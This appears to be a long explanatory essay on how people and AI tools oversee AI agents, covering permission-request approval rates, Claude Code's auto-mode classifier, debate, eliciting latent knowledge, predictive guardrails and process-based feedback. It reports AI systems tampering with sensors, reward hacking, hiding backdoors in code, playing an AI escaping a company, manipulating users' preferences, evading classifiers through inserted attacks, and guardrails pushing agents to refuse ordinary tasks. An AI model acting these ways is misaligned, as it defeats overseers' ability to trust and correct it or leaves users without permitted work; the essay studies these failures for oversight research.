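Anthropic has published figures from real use of Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. For a long time, Claude Code asked permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic gives a figure of 97% and argues that many users must be approving requests by reflex.

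An approval rate of 97% is not enough to show this. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, m the share of bad proposals that the overseer approves, and f the share of good proposals that the overseer refuses. The approval rate is then

A = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b × m

Two overseers can have the same approval rate, A, but approve very different shares of the bad proposals, m. Suppose that 3% of proposals are bad and an overseer refuses exactly those. Then A is 97% and m is 0. Now suppose that only one proposal in a thousand is bad and an overseer refuses 3% at random without reading any. A is still 97%, but m is also 97%, because this overseer approves bad proposals as often as good ones.

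Measuring m, the approval rate for bad proposals, requires proposals already known to be bad, and the simplest way to get them is to plant some. The result then has to be compared with 1 − f, the approval rate for good proposals. If the two rates are equal, as they were for the participants who could not edit plans in the study by He and colleagues, the verdicts do not distinguish good proposals from bad ones, however many the overseer refuses.

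In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 refused it, so the miss rate, m, was 86.4%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more requests. This decline suggests fatigue more than ignorance, because testers who could not recognise the danger would have missed it just as often at the start.

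The study supports a product Anthropic was promoting, an automatic approver that replaces most of these requests. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they would not lose their own files if they made a mistake. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Usage figures also suggest that many people have largely stopped approving individual commands. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

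Users seem to treat plans differently from single commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Plans come up less often and describe something the user cares about, so they may well get more attention. But users can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and we can't tell from the 39% how many of the plans they approved were bad.

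### Smaller questions and AI critics

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that help for overseers should mainly address their shortage of time. People could understand most AI actions given enough hours, but a project has to spread its oversight over a great many actions, and the time available for each one determines how subtle a fault the overseer can find. If an engineer needs two hours to find a security hole in a program, a two-minute review will miss it, but two minutes might be enough if an assistant picks out the twenty suspicious lines.

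The essay adds that developers should not assume the effort available for judging each action will stay at today's level. Very capable models may be able to learn from fewer examples. In that case, developers might train them better with a few high-effort verdicts than with many low-effort ones, and overseers would have longer to study each plan.

Breaking a plan into parts, as Ought recommends, can also save time, because each part is a smaller question to answer. Sometimes people may assume that the AI has handled one part adequately and check how the rest of the plan depends on it. A person judging an AI's route through a maze can look at where it ends and how long it takes, without knowing why the AI made each turn.

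The overseer still has to judge whether the parts add up to the whole task and whether the task is divided well. The currency plan failed because it put its two transactions in the same step. Each transaction was correct, so a person who checked them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

An AI critic can help by naming possible faults, and the overseer then has to decide whether each one is real and how much it matters. In the study by Si and colleagues, a critic could have greatly helped the people who first read the research ideas by listing the missing comparisons, the high computing costs and the dataset that did not exist. It would have been much less able to tell them whether an untested method would work, which was the question they were worst at answering.

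A critic also influences what the overseer thinks about. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. An overseer who only responds to the points a critic raises will miss whatever the critic misses. At the hospital, a critic that found twelve small clashes in timetable B might keep the manager busy without addressing whether the most urgent patients come first, so the manager has to notice that omission.

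### Debate between AIs

A single critic may also be wrong or dishonest. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may be able to settle a large question by checking only the few points where they disagree. For a plan, the question might be whether timetable B will delay any urgent operation. If one AI names a patient and the other can't show when that patient will have surgery, the manager has learned of a possible delay without having to understand the timetable.

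The judge still has to decide which side wins each disputed point. This becomes difficult if a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and tangled that the honest one knows it is wrong but can't find the faulty step in time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) mention two other weaknesses in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*: advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge, and some conclusions may be easier to argue for than others, whether or not they are true.

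Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a more capable AI. In their own experiment, two language models debated questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They took opposite sides for three rounds, and a language model judge then chose between them. More capable judges chose correctly more often, while more capable debaters were not noticeably better at misleading them. The pattern was similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, greater capability barely helped the judges either. The results are encouraging for AI judges, but the experiment didn't test how well people would judge the same debates.

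### Dividing the verdicts between people and AI

An AI can also judge some actions itself and leave the rest to people. Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Commands that only read files go through automatically, as do edits inside the user's project. A classifier, a language model told what to block, judges everything else. When it refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in one session.

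Anthropic compared this classifier with the 1,053 testers on the same dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so adding a human to every decision would have barely improved on the classifier alone.

A second overseer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers would have caught about 16 of those if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed also tended to look harmless to people.

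The company also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

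The classifier did less well on some harder cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. A quick first check missed only 6.6% of the 52 but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions, so the system added a slower second check of whatever the first one flagged. The second check removed most of the false alarms but also let through more actions that should have been blocked.

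In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up some proposed changes, and the agent might do so by overwriting the shared record of earlier versions. The classifier would identify this as destructive but treat the vague request as permission.

This suggests having an AI watch for destructive commands, since it doesn't get tired, and leaving questions of intent to the user, who knows what they meant by their request. The system could ask the user only when an action is clearly risky and their wishes are unclear. Users would then get far fewer requests, which matters if people's attention fades after the first fifty. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier when the stakes are high. The study with the testers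 is consistent with this advice, since it measured how people typically respond to permission requests, not how well a careful expert can do.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations of why its actions are safe, because a persuasive explanation might lead the classifier to approve a dangerous one. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its earlier actions, the classifier did worse on the test of unwanted actions. Hiding the explanation would not help a hospital manager who needs it to understand timetable B. But an overseer can recognise many bad actions without an explanation, and can look at those before reading the AI's case for them.

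Apollo Research, a British company that works on AI safety, tried to defeat the classifier by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the share of attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples it was given.

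Results like these apply to one system and one kind of action. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* also cites evidence that the quality of AI judges varies greatly from task to task. Before people hand any type of judgement over to an AI, they need to compare its verdicts with reliable human ones on a sample of the same work, and repeat the comparison when the work changes.

### When the AI is more capable than its overseer

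Comparison with human verdicts becomes less useful as AI systems propose things that people can't judge reliably. Engels and colleagues tried to estimate how well oversight would work when the AI under review is more capable than the AI checking it. They set language models against each other in four games. One was the debate described above, with the judge as overseer. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another tries to stop it, and a third narrates the results.

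The researchers gave each model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_G is the overseer's rating in the game and E_H is the opponent's. The overseer's chance of winning is one half if the ratings are equal and one in eleven if the opponent is 400 points ahead. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, to measure how much an increase in general ability improved a model's performance in each role.

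| Game | Effect of a more capable overseer | Effect of a more capable opponent | Estimated oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Large improvement | Smaller improvement | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improvement | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Slight improvement | Large improvement | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Improvement | Almost none | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimate for debate gives the judge almost no advantage over guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The figure for debate is much better than those for the other games, but a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins.

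The last column also assumes that people oversee in stages, to make the best use of the gap in ability. A trusted model checks a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Adding stages therefore helps in some games but not in others. A single stage is usually best when the opponent has the advantage even against an overseer of equal ability.

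Backdoor Code is the most worrying game because general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. But more capable attackers won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of less capable attackers. The backdoors were also simple enough that a person could often spot them.

The table is useful mainly for showing that the balance between overseer and opponent depends heavily on the task. It does not give the chance that a person will catch a dangerous plan, since no people took part in these games and the models attacked because a prompt told them to. A model trained to deceive might be better at it. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the estimates extend straight lines fitted to their results.

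### Do assistants learn as fast as planners?

Christiano's hope for assisted oversight depends on that balance, since his assistants have to keep up with the AI that makes the plans. One objection is that, to protect the world from dangerous AI, a planner might one day have to propose something far more complex and risky than anything it met in training. Developers can't safely practise on such plans, so they can't show an assistant which ones turned out well, and it's unclear why the assistant's judgement would carry over to them.

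One answer is that the assistant's skill should carry over if the planner's does, since developers can build both from the same neural network and train them on the same data. Developers reward the planner when a person with AI help judges the consequences of its plan to be good, and they reward the assistant when such a person judges its answers to be accurate. Whatever the network learns about the world is then available to both. If the planner uses a calculator, the assistant also gets the result, and it can give the step a low score beforehand if it looks risky.

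Sharing a network does not guarantee that the assistant will use everything in it. Suppose the hospital's AI has learned that a certain ward always runs late, and uses this when drawing up timetable B. It might still leave out the ward's delays when asked whether the timetable is safe. If people had no way of knowing about the delays, training would never have penalised such an answer. Much of Christiano's own research has dealt with this problem of an AI acting on knowledge that it does not use when answering questions.

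Another objection is that the network may do only part of the planning. An AI that keeps notes, uses tools and works with other AIs can produce plans that no single part worked out. An assistant with full access to one network might then find no trace of a harmful purpose, because it emerged from how the parts worked together. The reply is that some person or AI had to set up the arrangement, and overseers could have judged that decision at the time. But this only helps if they could have foreseen what the arrangement would do.

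The games in Engels and colleagues' study give some support to both sides, since general ability helped the overseer more in three of them and the attacker more in Backdoor Code. Developers who intend to rely on AI assistants can run the same comparison on their own tasks, using models too weak to do much harm. If ability helps the planner more than the assistant on those tasks, they have reason to expect trouble with stronger models, and they can learn this before training them. A favourable result is weaker evidence, because it may not hold for more capable models.

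## Judging predicted effects

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a "genie", an AI that carries out one broad command and then waits for the next. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, mentions a preview function, in which such an AI would describe its planned actions before taking them. The user could call off the command if the preview looked wrong.

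A predictor takes the AI's plan and describes what would follow, and the overseer judges that description. The genie's preview works this way only if it shows results, because a user who sees only a list of actions is still judging the plan.

Judging predicted effects avoids much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether people can check plans that rely on unfamiliar knowledge. A thirteenth-century reader who could not understand the design for an air conditioner would still understand a forecast that the room will be cold by noon. An overseer who dislikes the forecast can also reject the plan before it does any harm.

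In exchange, the overseer depends on the predictor, whose forecast replaces the overseer's own. Let d be a description of effects, F(d | a) the probability the predictor gives to d if plan a goes ahead, and U(d) the value the overseer puts on that description. The plan's score is

Q(a) = Σ F(d | a) × U(d)

The plan's true expected value has the same form:

T(a) = Σ P(d | a) × W(d, a)

Here P(d | a) is the real probability that events will match the description, and W(d, a) is the plan's average value when they do, counting everything the description leaves out.

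The score can be wrong because the forecast is inaccurate (F differs from P). If the predictor gives the hospital's timetable B a 60% chance of working when the true chance is 95%, B's score falls from 9 to 2 and the manager picks plan A. The score can also be wrong because the description omits something important (U differs from W). The forecast of plan C's recorded waiting time was accurate but left something important out.

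A hospital can find inaccurate forecasts by later comparing them with its records, but the comparison won't show that a forecast left out some patients, because the records leave out the same ones.

### A forecast of what the camera will show

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine such omissions in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the vault through a camera but can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it.

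The AI is built around a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted footage the second model would judge to be good. Nobody has to understand the actions, so the AI can use defences that the owner could never have designed.

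The search may also find actions that replace the diamond with a fake, or that make the camera show a diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted footage looks perfect and matches what the camera will show, so people approve the actions.

The owner could add more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. It might fail against a sophisticated enough plan, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it. Developers could avoid building such AIs, but if the design works very well, somebody will probably build one anyway.

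### Asking the predictor what it knows

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to question the predictor. To forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering in its internal calculations. The researchers call such information latent knowledge, and the problem of getting an AI to report it is known as eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. If the owner could ask whether the diamond will still be on its pedestal and get an honest "no", the owner could refuse the plan without knowing how the theft works.

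The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. Developers have to train it on cases where people are sure of the answer. They could get such cases by letting a weak AI operate the vault, because its tampering would be crude and easy to see. They would then hope that the reporter's answers stay accurate when a stronger AI tampers more skilfully.

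At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at every point in space, and the translator would find the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from only the footage and the actions.

| Case | Is the diamond really there? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
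|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody interferes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: an obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| Training: clumsy camera tampering | No | No | No | No |
| Later: tampering nobody can detect | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the human ones. Both reporters match them perfectly in the first three cases, so they get the same training score. More answers of the same kind would not help, because each comes from a person looking at footage and actions, and the human simulator imitates how that person answers.

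Human mistakes make the problem worse. If people get 2 answers in 100 wrong, the direct translator loses marks on those two, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and gets full marks. If training produces the human simulator, the search can again choose any tampering that people would not notice.

This argument does not establish that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. They find it plausible that a network would learn the direct translator, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They object that developers would have no way of knowing which reporter they had.

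### Where the problem stands

Later proposals try to give the two reporters different scores. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of competition entries, describes one that uses pairs of imagined worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, but the footage is identical. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, so developers could reward a reporter whose answers differ between the two. However, this reward does not specify how the answers should differ, so a reporter whose answers depended on the voltage in some hidden wire might earn it too.

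In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would have made real progress on the problem or understood clearly why it was hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a formal reason for the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that no feedback-based training method can guarantee an honest AI if the feedback depends only on the AI's behaviour, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings, or methods that usually succeed but offer no guarantee.

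The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to tell from the predictor's internals whether it forecasts a diamond on camera because the diamond will stay or because someone will tamper with the camera. In *returning to arc*, the organisation's executive director describes its main programme as an ambitious bet on finding explanations of how networks produce their behaviour and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

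Other researchers accept the lack of a guarantee and test what works on current models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a language model a second, honest persona that reviews the first one's behaviour. Most of the paper's measurements come from one reward-hacking model that Anthropic built as a test case. Other kinds of misalignment remain untested, and people can still trick the honest persona with prompts aimed at it. A test case with a known fault is also easier than the vault, because the researchers know what an honest answer would be.

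*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is. When using the trained model, developers ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. Unlike the vault's reporter, this model has a trend to extend from weak oversight to strong. But nobody can supply examples from the ideal evaluator, so developers still have to trust that the trend continues.

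### Plans unlike any the predictor has met

A predictor learns from plans already carried out and is least reliable on plans unlike them. Suppose the hospital's predictor has seen only timetables with up to ten operations a day in each theatre. It might forecast that thirty a day would triple the number of patients treated. A search for the plan with the best forecast will quickly find that timetable, because errors that make a plan's forecast too favourable also make the plan more likely to be chosen.

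Developers can run such a search before they let the AI act. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019) uses this idea in a method called ReQueST. A learned model of the environment produces imaginary runs of behaviour, a person rates them, and a reward model learns from the ratings. An agent starts acting, guided by the reward model, only after this training.

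ReQueST chooses four kinds of imaginary runs to show a person: runs for which the reward model's prediction is uncertain, runs with very high predicted reward, runs with very low predicted reward, and runs unlike those already rated. If a run with very high predicted reward looks terrible to the person, they have found a reward hack before any agent has used it. Runs with very low predicted reward let the person label a crash without a real one happening.

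Agents trained this way performed at least twice as well as agents trained with adapted versions of earlier methods. These tests used simulated people, and the tasks were moving around a flat space and driving in a car-racing game. In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST with real people on a task of collecting objects in a three-dimensional world. They reported about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning produced.

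In ReQueST, the person's ratings correct mistakes in how the reward model values a predicted run (U in the formula), but not mistakes in the prediction itself (F). If the learned model shows a car staying on the track at a speed where it would really skid off, the person gives a high rating to something that would never happen.

### A correct forecast that leaves out the harm

The vault's camera can't capture the theft. A forecast can also omit a harm that would be easy to describe, because nobody asked about it.

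*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer-operating agent that has to get a project's code running. The agent upgrades the computer's main copy of Python, a programming language. A forecast that the upgrade will succeed and the code will run is correct, but other programs on the computer depend on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system.

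The paper concludes that predicting what will happen is different from predicting whether it is safe. Its predictor therefore receives a list of safety rules with each proposed action. The predictor describes the immediate change to the screen and the likely effect on the rest of the task, then names any rules the action would break.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this distinction. It compared versions of one small model on predicting a phone's next screen and on recognising unsafe behaviour in recorded sessions, half of which were unsafe. Extra training on predicting screens raised prediction accuracy from 70.2% to 71.4%, but the share of unsafe sessions the model recognised fell from 64% to 51%. A version also trained on safety examples predicted screens with 76.2% accuracy and recognised 79% of the unsafe sessions, but it wrongly flagged about 40%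 of the safe sessions, compared with 27% for the original model.

Safety rules and examples focus the forecast on harms that somebody has already thought of. The hospital could require every forecast to include what happens to patients who leave the waiting list, which would expose plan C. But this requirement would not expose a plan that harmed patients in a way no rule covered.

### When the AI forecasts its own results

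Bostrom's genie writes its own preview of a plan's effects. If developers reward it for getting plans approved, it can earn that reward by improving the plan or by making the preview more flattering, and the latter may be easier.

Developers could reward the forecasts separately, for accuracy. But they can measure accuracy only for plans they carry out, and only against what they later observe. An AI rewarded this way would learn to forecast the camera footage correctly and could still leave out the theft.

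They could also use a separate predictor that gains nothing if the plan is approved. It would have to understand the plan well enough to forecast its results, the same difficulty Christiano's assistants face. If it can't tell whether timetable B would succeed, its forecast may be no better than the manager's guess.

### Checking an agent's actions before they run

Several groups have recently built checks that predict the effects of an AI agent's actions in software. In their experiments, a program or a language model judges the predictions instead of a human overseer, so the experiments test the predictors but not how well people would judge the predictions.

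In SafePred, an agent proposes an action and a language model predicts its effects. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its overall plan and tries again. Chen and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, an old model, as the agent. They used two benchmarks, OS-Harm, which covers misbehaviour and attacks on a desktop computer, and WASP, which plants malicious instructions in web pages. One of the methods they compared with SafePred, HarmonyGuard, judges an action against safety rules without predicting its later effects.

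| Protection | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Most of the safety improvement was therefore possible without prediction. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed harm, where foresight should matter most, SafePred raised compliance from 93.2% to 100%, but that is a difference of three tasks out of 44, and a language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules.

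SafePred's larger advantage was in completing tasks, much of which may come from the advice it gives the agent. When each system only had to label recorded steps in WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps, while HarmonyGuard was right 89.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.2%.

SeerGuard similarly checks agents that operate a phone. In one case, a note inside an app contained an instruction to buy 100 shares. SeerGuard predicted the financial loss and stopped the agent before it could trade. But its forecasts of the next screen are far from perfect, with 76.2% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50% and people scored 83.2%.

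Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard with three agents on 150 high-risk tasks and 100 low-risk ones. Their combined scores imply that the agents completed between 37% and 46% of the high-risk tasks without SeerGuard and between 13% and 16% with it. With SeerGuard, the agents also refused between 17% and 26% of the low-risk tasks, up from 1% or less. The agent based on GPT-5.1 completed about 92% of low-risk tasks without SeerGuard but 65% with it, which is a serious drawback for anyone using a phone for ordinary errands.

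Results also vary greatly between sets of tasks. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested SafePred on four benchmarks, where it caught between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs. On SafetyDrift, where danger builds up over several steps, it caught 37.0% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 44.4% of safe ones. These figures are much worse than those reported by SafePred's developers, though they come from the developers of a rival system.

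DreamGuard, the rival, caught 96.3% of unsafe runs on SafetyDrift, with false alarms on 3.7% of safe runs, but it had trained on other runs from that benchmark. On the three benchmarks it had not trained on, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones. Even a 10% false alarm rate would be a burden in ordinary use. If one run in a thousand were unsafe, there would be about a hundred needless interruptions for every unsafe run.

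DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, whereas SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests. DreamGuard is faster because it produces risk scores without a readable description of what would happen. An overseer can act on such a score but can't examine the predicted effects and disagree with it, as the genie's preview was meant to allow.

### Does the forecast make the agent safer?

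Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to measure how much of the benefit comes from the forecasts themselves. They ran four agents on office tasks with rules about access and privacy. Each agent worked without forecasts, with forecasts on request, and with a gate that blocked any action whose forecast looked too risky. Normally, the same language model both acted and made the forecasts. The table gives scores out of 100 for following safety rules, with task completion in brackets.

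| Agent | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 (83.6) | 73.4 (84.4) | 85.1 (82.4) |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 (88.1) | 70.1 (88.2) | 72.2 (88.2) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 (85.7) | 62.5 (84.2) | 74.5 (77.3) |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 (89.8) | 75.1 (83.3) | 78.3 (85.2) |

The gate made all four agents safer on these tasks but used 6.3 times as many tokens on average. Optional forecasts made two of the agents slightly less safe. Agents asked for a forecast in between a quarter and a half of office tasks. They usually changed their action afterwards, but seldom from an unsafe one to a safe one. One agent received a forecast of zero risk and published a document without checking further. On simulated household tasks, even the gate had mixed effects. The share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell from 28% to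 21% for GLM.

Zhao and colleagues also used recorded runs to test forecasts up to six actions ahead. Several predictors missed many more of the risky actions after the first step, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Accuracy is misleading here because most actions are safe. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that never gives a warning is 95% accurate but misses all 5.

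In another experiment, the researchers kept the gate's verdicts for the Qwen agent but replaced the explanations with irrelevant text. The agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. The gate was still blocking the agent with verdicts based on the original forecasts, so the result mainly suggests that the refusals accounted for the safety and the explanations helped the agent finish its work. The researchers instead take the result as a sign that agents don't use forecasts faithfully.

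They then reversed the verdicts as well, so that the gate blocked actions forecast to be safe and allowed those forecast to be risky. The safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with correct forecasts, while completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score isn't evidence that a predictive check works unless the agent also completes its tasks.

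Better forecasts of single actions may not help much either. The researchers replaced the forecasts with the results of running each action in a sandbox, which removes most of the uncertainty about its immediate effects. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as its 85.1 with forecasts. Some violations came later in the run, after an action that had passed its check.

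## Judging realised effects

An overseer who waits until the whole plan has run can catch late violations that checks on single actions miss, if someone measures those violations.

### What running a plan adds

Reading a plan and forecasting its effects both rely on somebody's beliefs about how the world works, but the effects of running the plan don't depend on those beliefs. Timetable B could save nine days per patient even though the manager, the staff and the predictor all expected confusion, and the hospital would then learn that its beliefs were wrong.

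Judging results therefore lets an AI find methods that nobody could have taught it. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can train an AI to lay out computer chips by measuring each layout's area and power consumption. Judging the AI's design decisions one by one would take detailed expert knowledge.

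Board games suit this approach unusually well because results come quickly, a bad move harms nobody, and winning is all the developers want. A hospital timetable takes longer to show results, can harm patients if it is bad, and has to meet more than one goal.

### Harm, delay and luck

Realised effects can be judged only after any harm has happened, and the judgement can take months. By then other things have changed. If waiting times fall over the six months after the hospital adopts timetable B, the cause may be the timetable or a mild winter. The hospital cannot observe what those months would have been like under the old timetable, but it can learn something about this by keeping the old one in a few similar departments.

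Even prompt and accurate results can mislead an overseer who sees only a few of them. Suppose a safe plan gains 4 every time, while a risky one gains 5 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 100 in the other, for an average loss of 0.25 per run. Ten runs of the risky plan have about a 60% chance of including no failure. If they include none, an overseer who compares them with ten runs of the safe plan will prefer the risky one, and so will an AI that learns from the same runs.

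The AI may also be able to change the measurement. The camera in the diamond vault is imaginary, but Farquhar and colleagues have trained a simple agent that learned to block a camera to collect more reward. Uesato and colleagues describe a less obvious possibility, in which an assistant trained to maximise its users' reported satisfaction gradually steers them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Developers can penalise any tampering they notice, but it is hard to say how they would measure a shift in what users want.

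### Final answers and reasoning steps in mathematics

Researchers could easily compare feedback on results with feedback on steps in mathematics, because a program can check a final answer and a wrong one harms nobody. These experiments show more about accuracy and cost than about danger, because a reasoning step isn't an action in the world.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained two versions of a language model to solve primary-school maths word problems. One was trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer, and the other was trained to imitate solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers chose among these by majority vote or with a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions based on whether their final answers were right. Human raters also checked the reasoning behind correct answers for mistakes.

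| Feedback in training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on final answers and training on written solutions produced similar numbers of wrong answers, although the final answers contained far less information, at most four tokens (words or parts of words) per problem compared with hundreds for a written solution. The versions trained on answers had more flawed reasoning, but how much more is uncertain because raters often disagreed. In the majority-vote comparison, the answer-trained version's rate of flawed reasoning was 7.9% if both raters had to see a mistake and 31.7% if only one did. The rates for the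 solution-trained version were 4.8% and 18.0%.

In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model's reasoning included the claim that there are two days in a day, but its answer, 12, was correct. A program that checks only the answer gives this solution full marks.

Although the reward model was trained only on final answers, its judgements matched human judgements of individual steps 85% of the time, more often than they matched the correctness of the final answer (77%). Recognising a wrong step is probably easier for such a model than working out the answer. Training a model to satisfy this reward model instead of the answer checker reduced flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%.

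In mathematics, rewarding correct answers discourages wrong steps, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not happen outside mathematics. In other work, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reported a clearer advantage for judging steps. The OpenAI team used harder problems and a more capable model, GPT-4, and collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. A reward model trained on these labels chose one of many solutions to each problem, and it chose correctly for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority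 vote.

The researchers had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so they also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large step-level reward model to provide the labels. Feedback on steps again did better. Lightman and colleagues think the earlier study found little difference in final answers because it had few step labels. They argue that safer training might improve performance, which would remove a major reason for developers to avoid it.

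But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. During training, that model can learn to produce solutions that the reward model scores too highly.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 learned from final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

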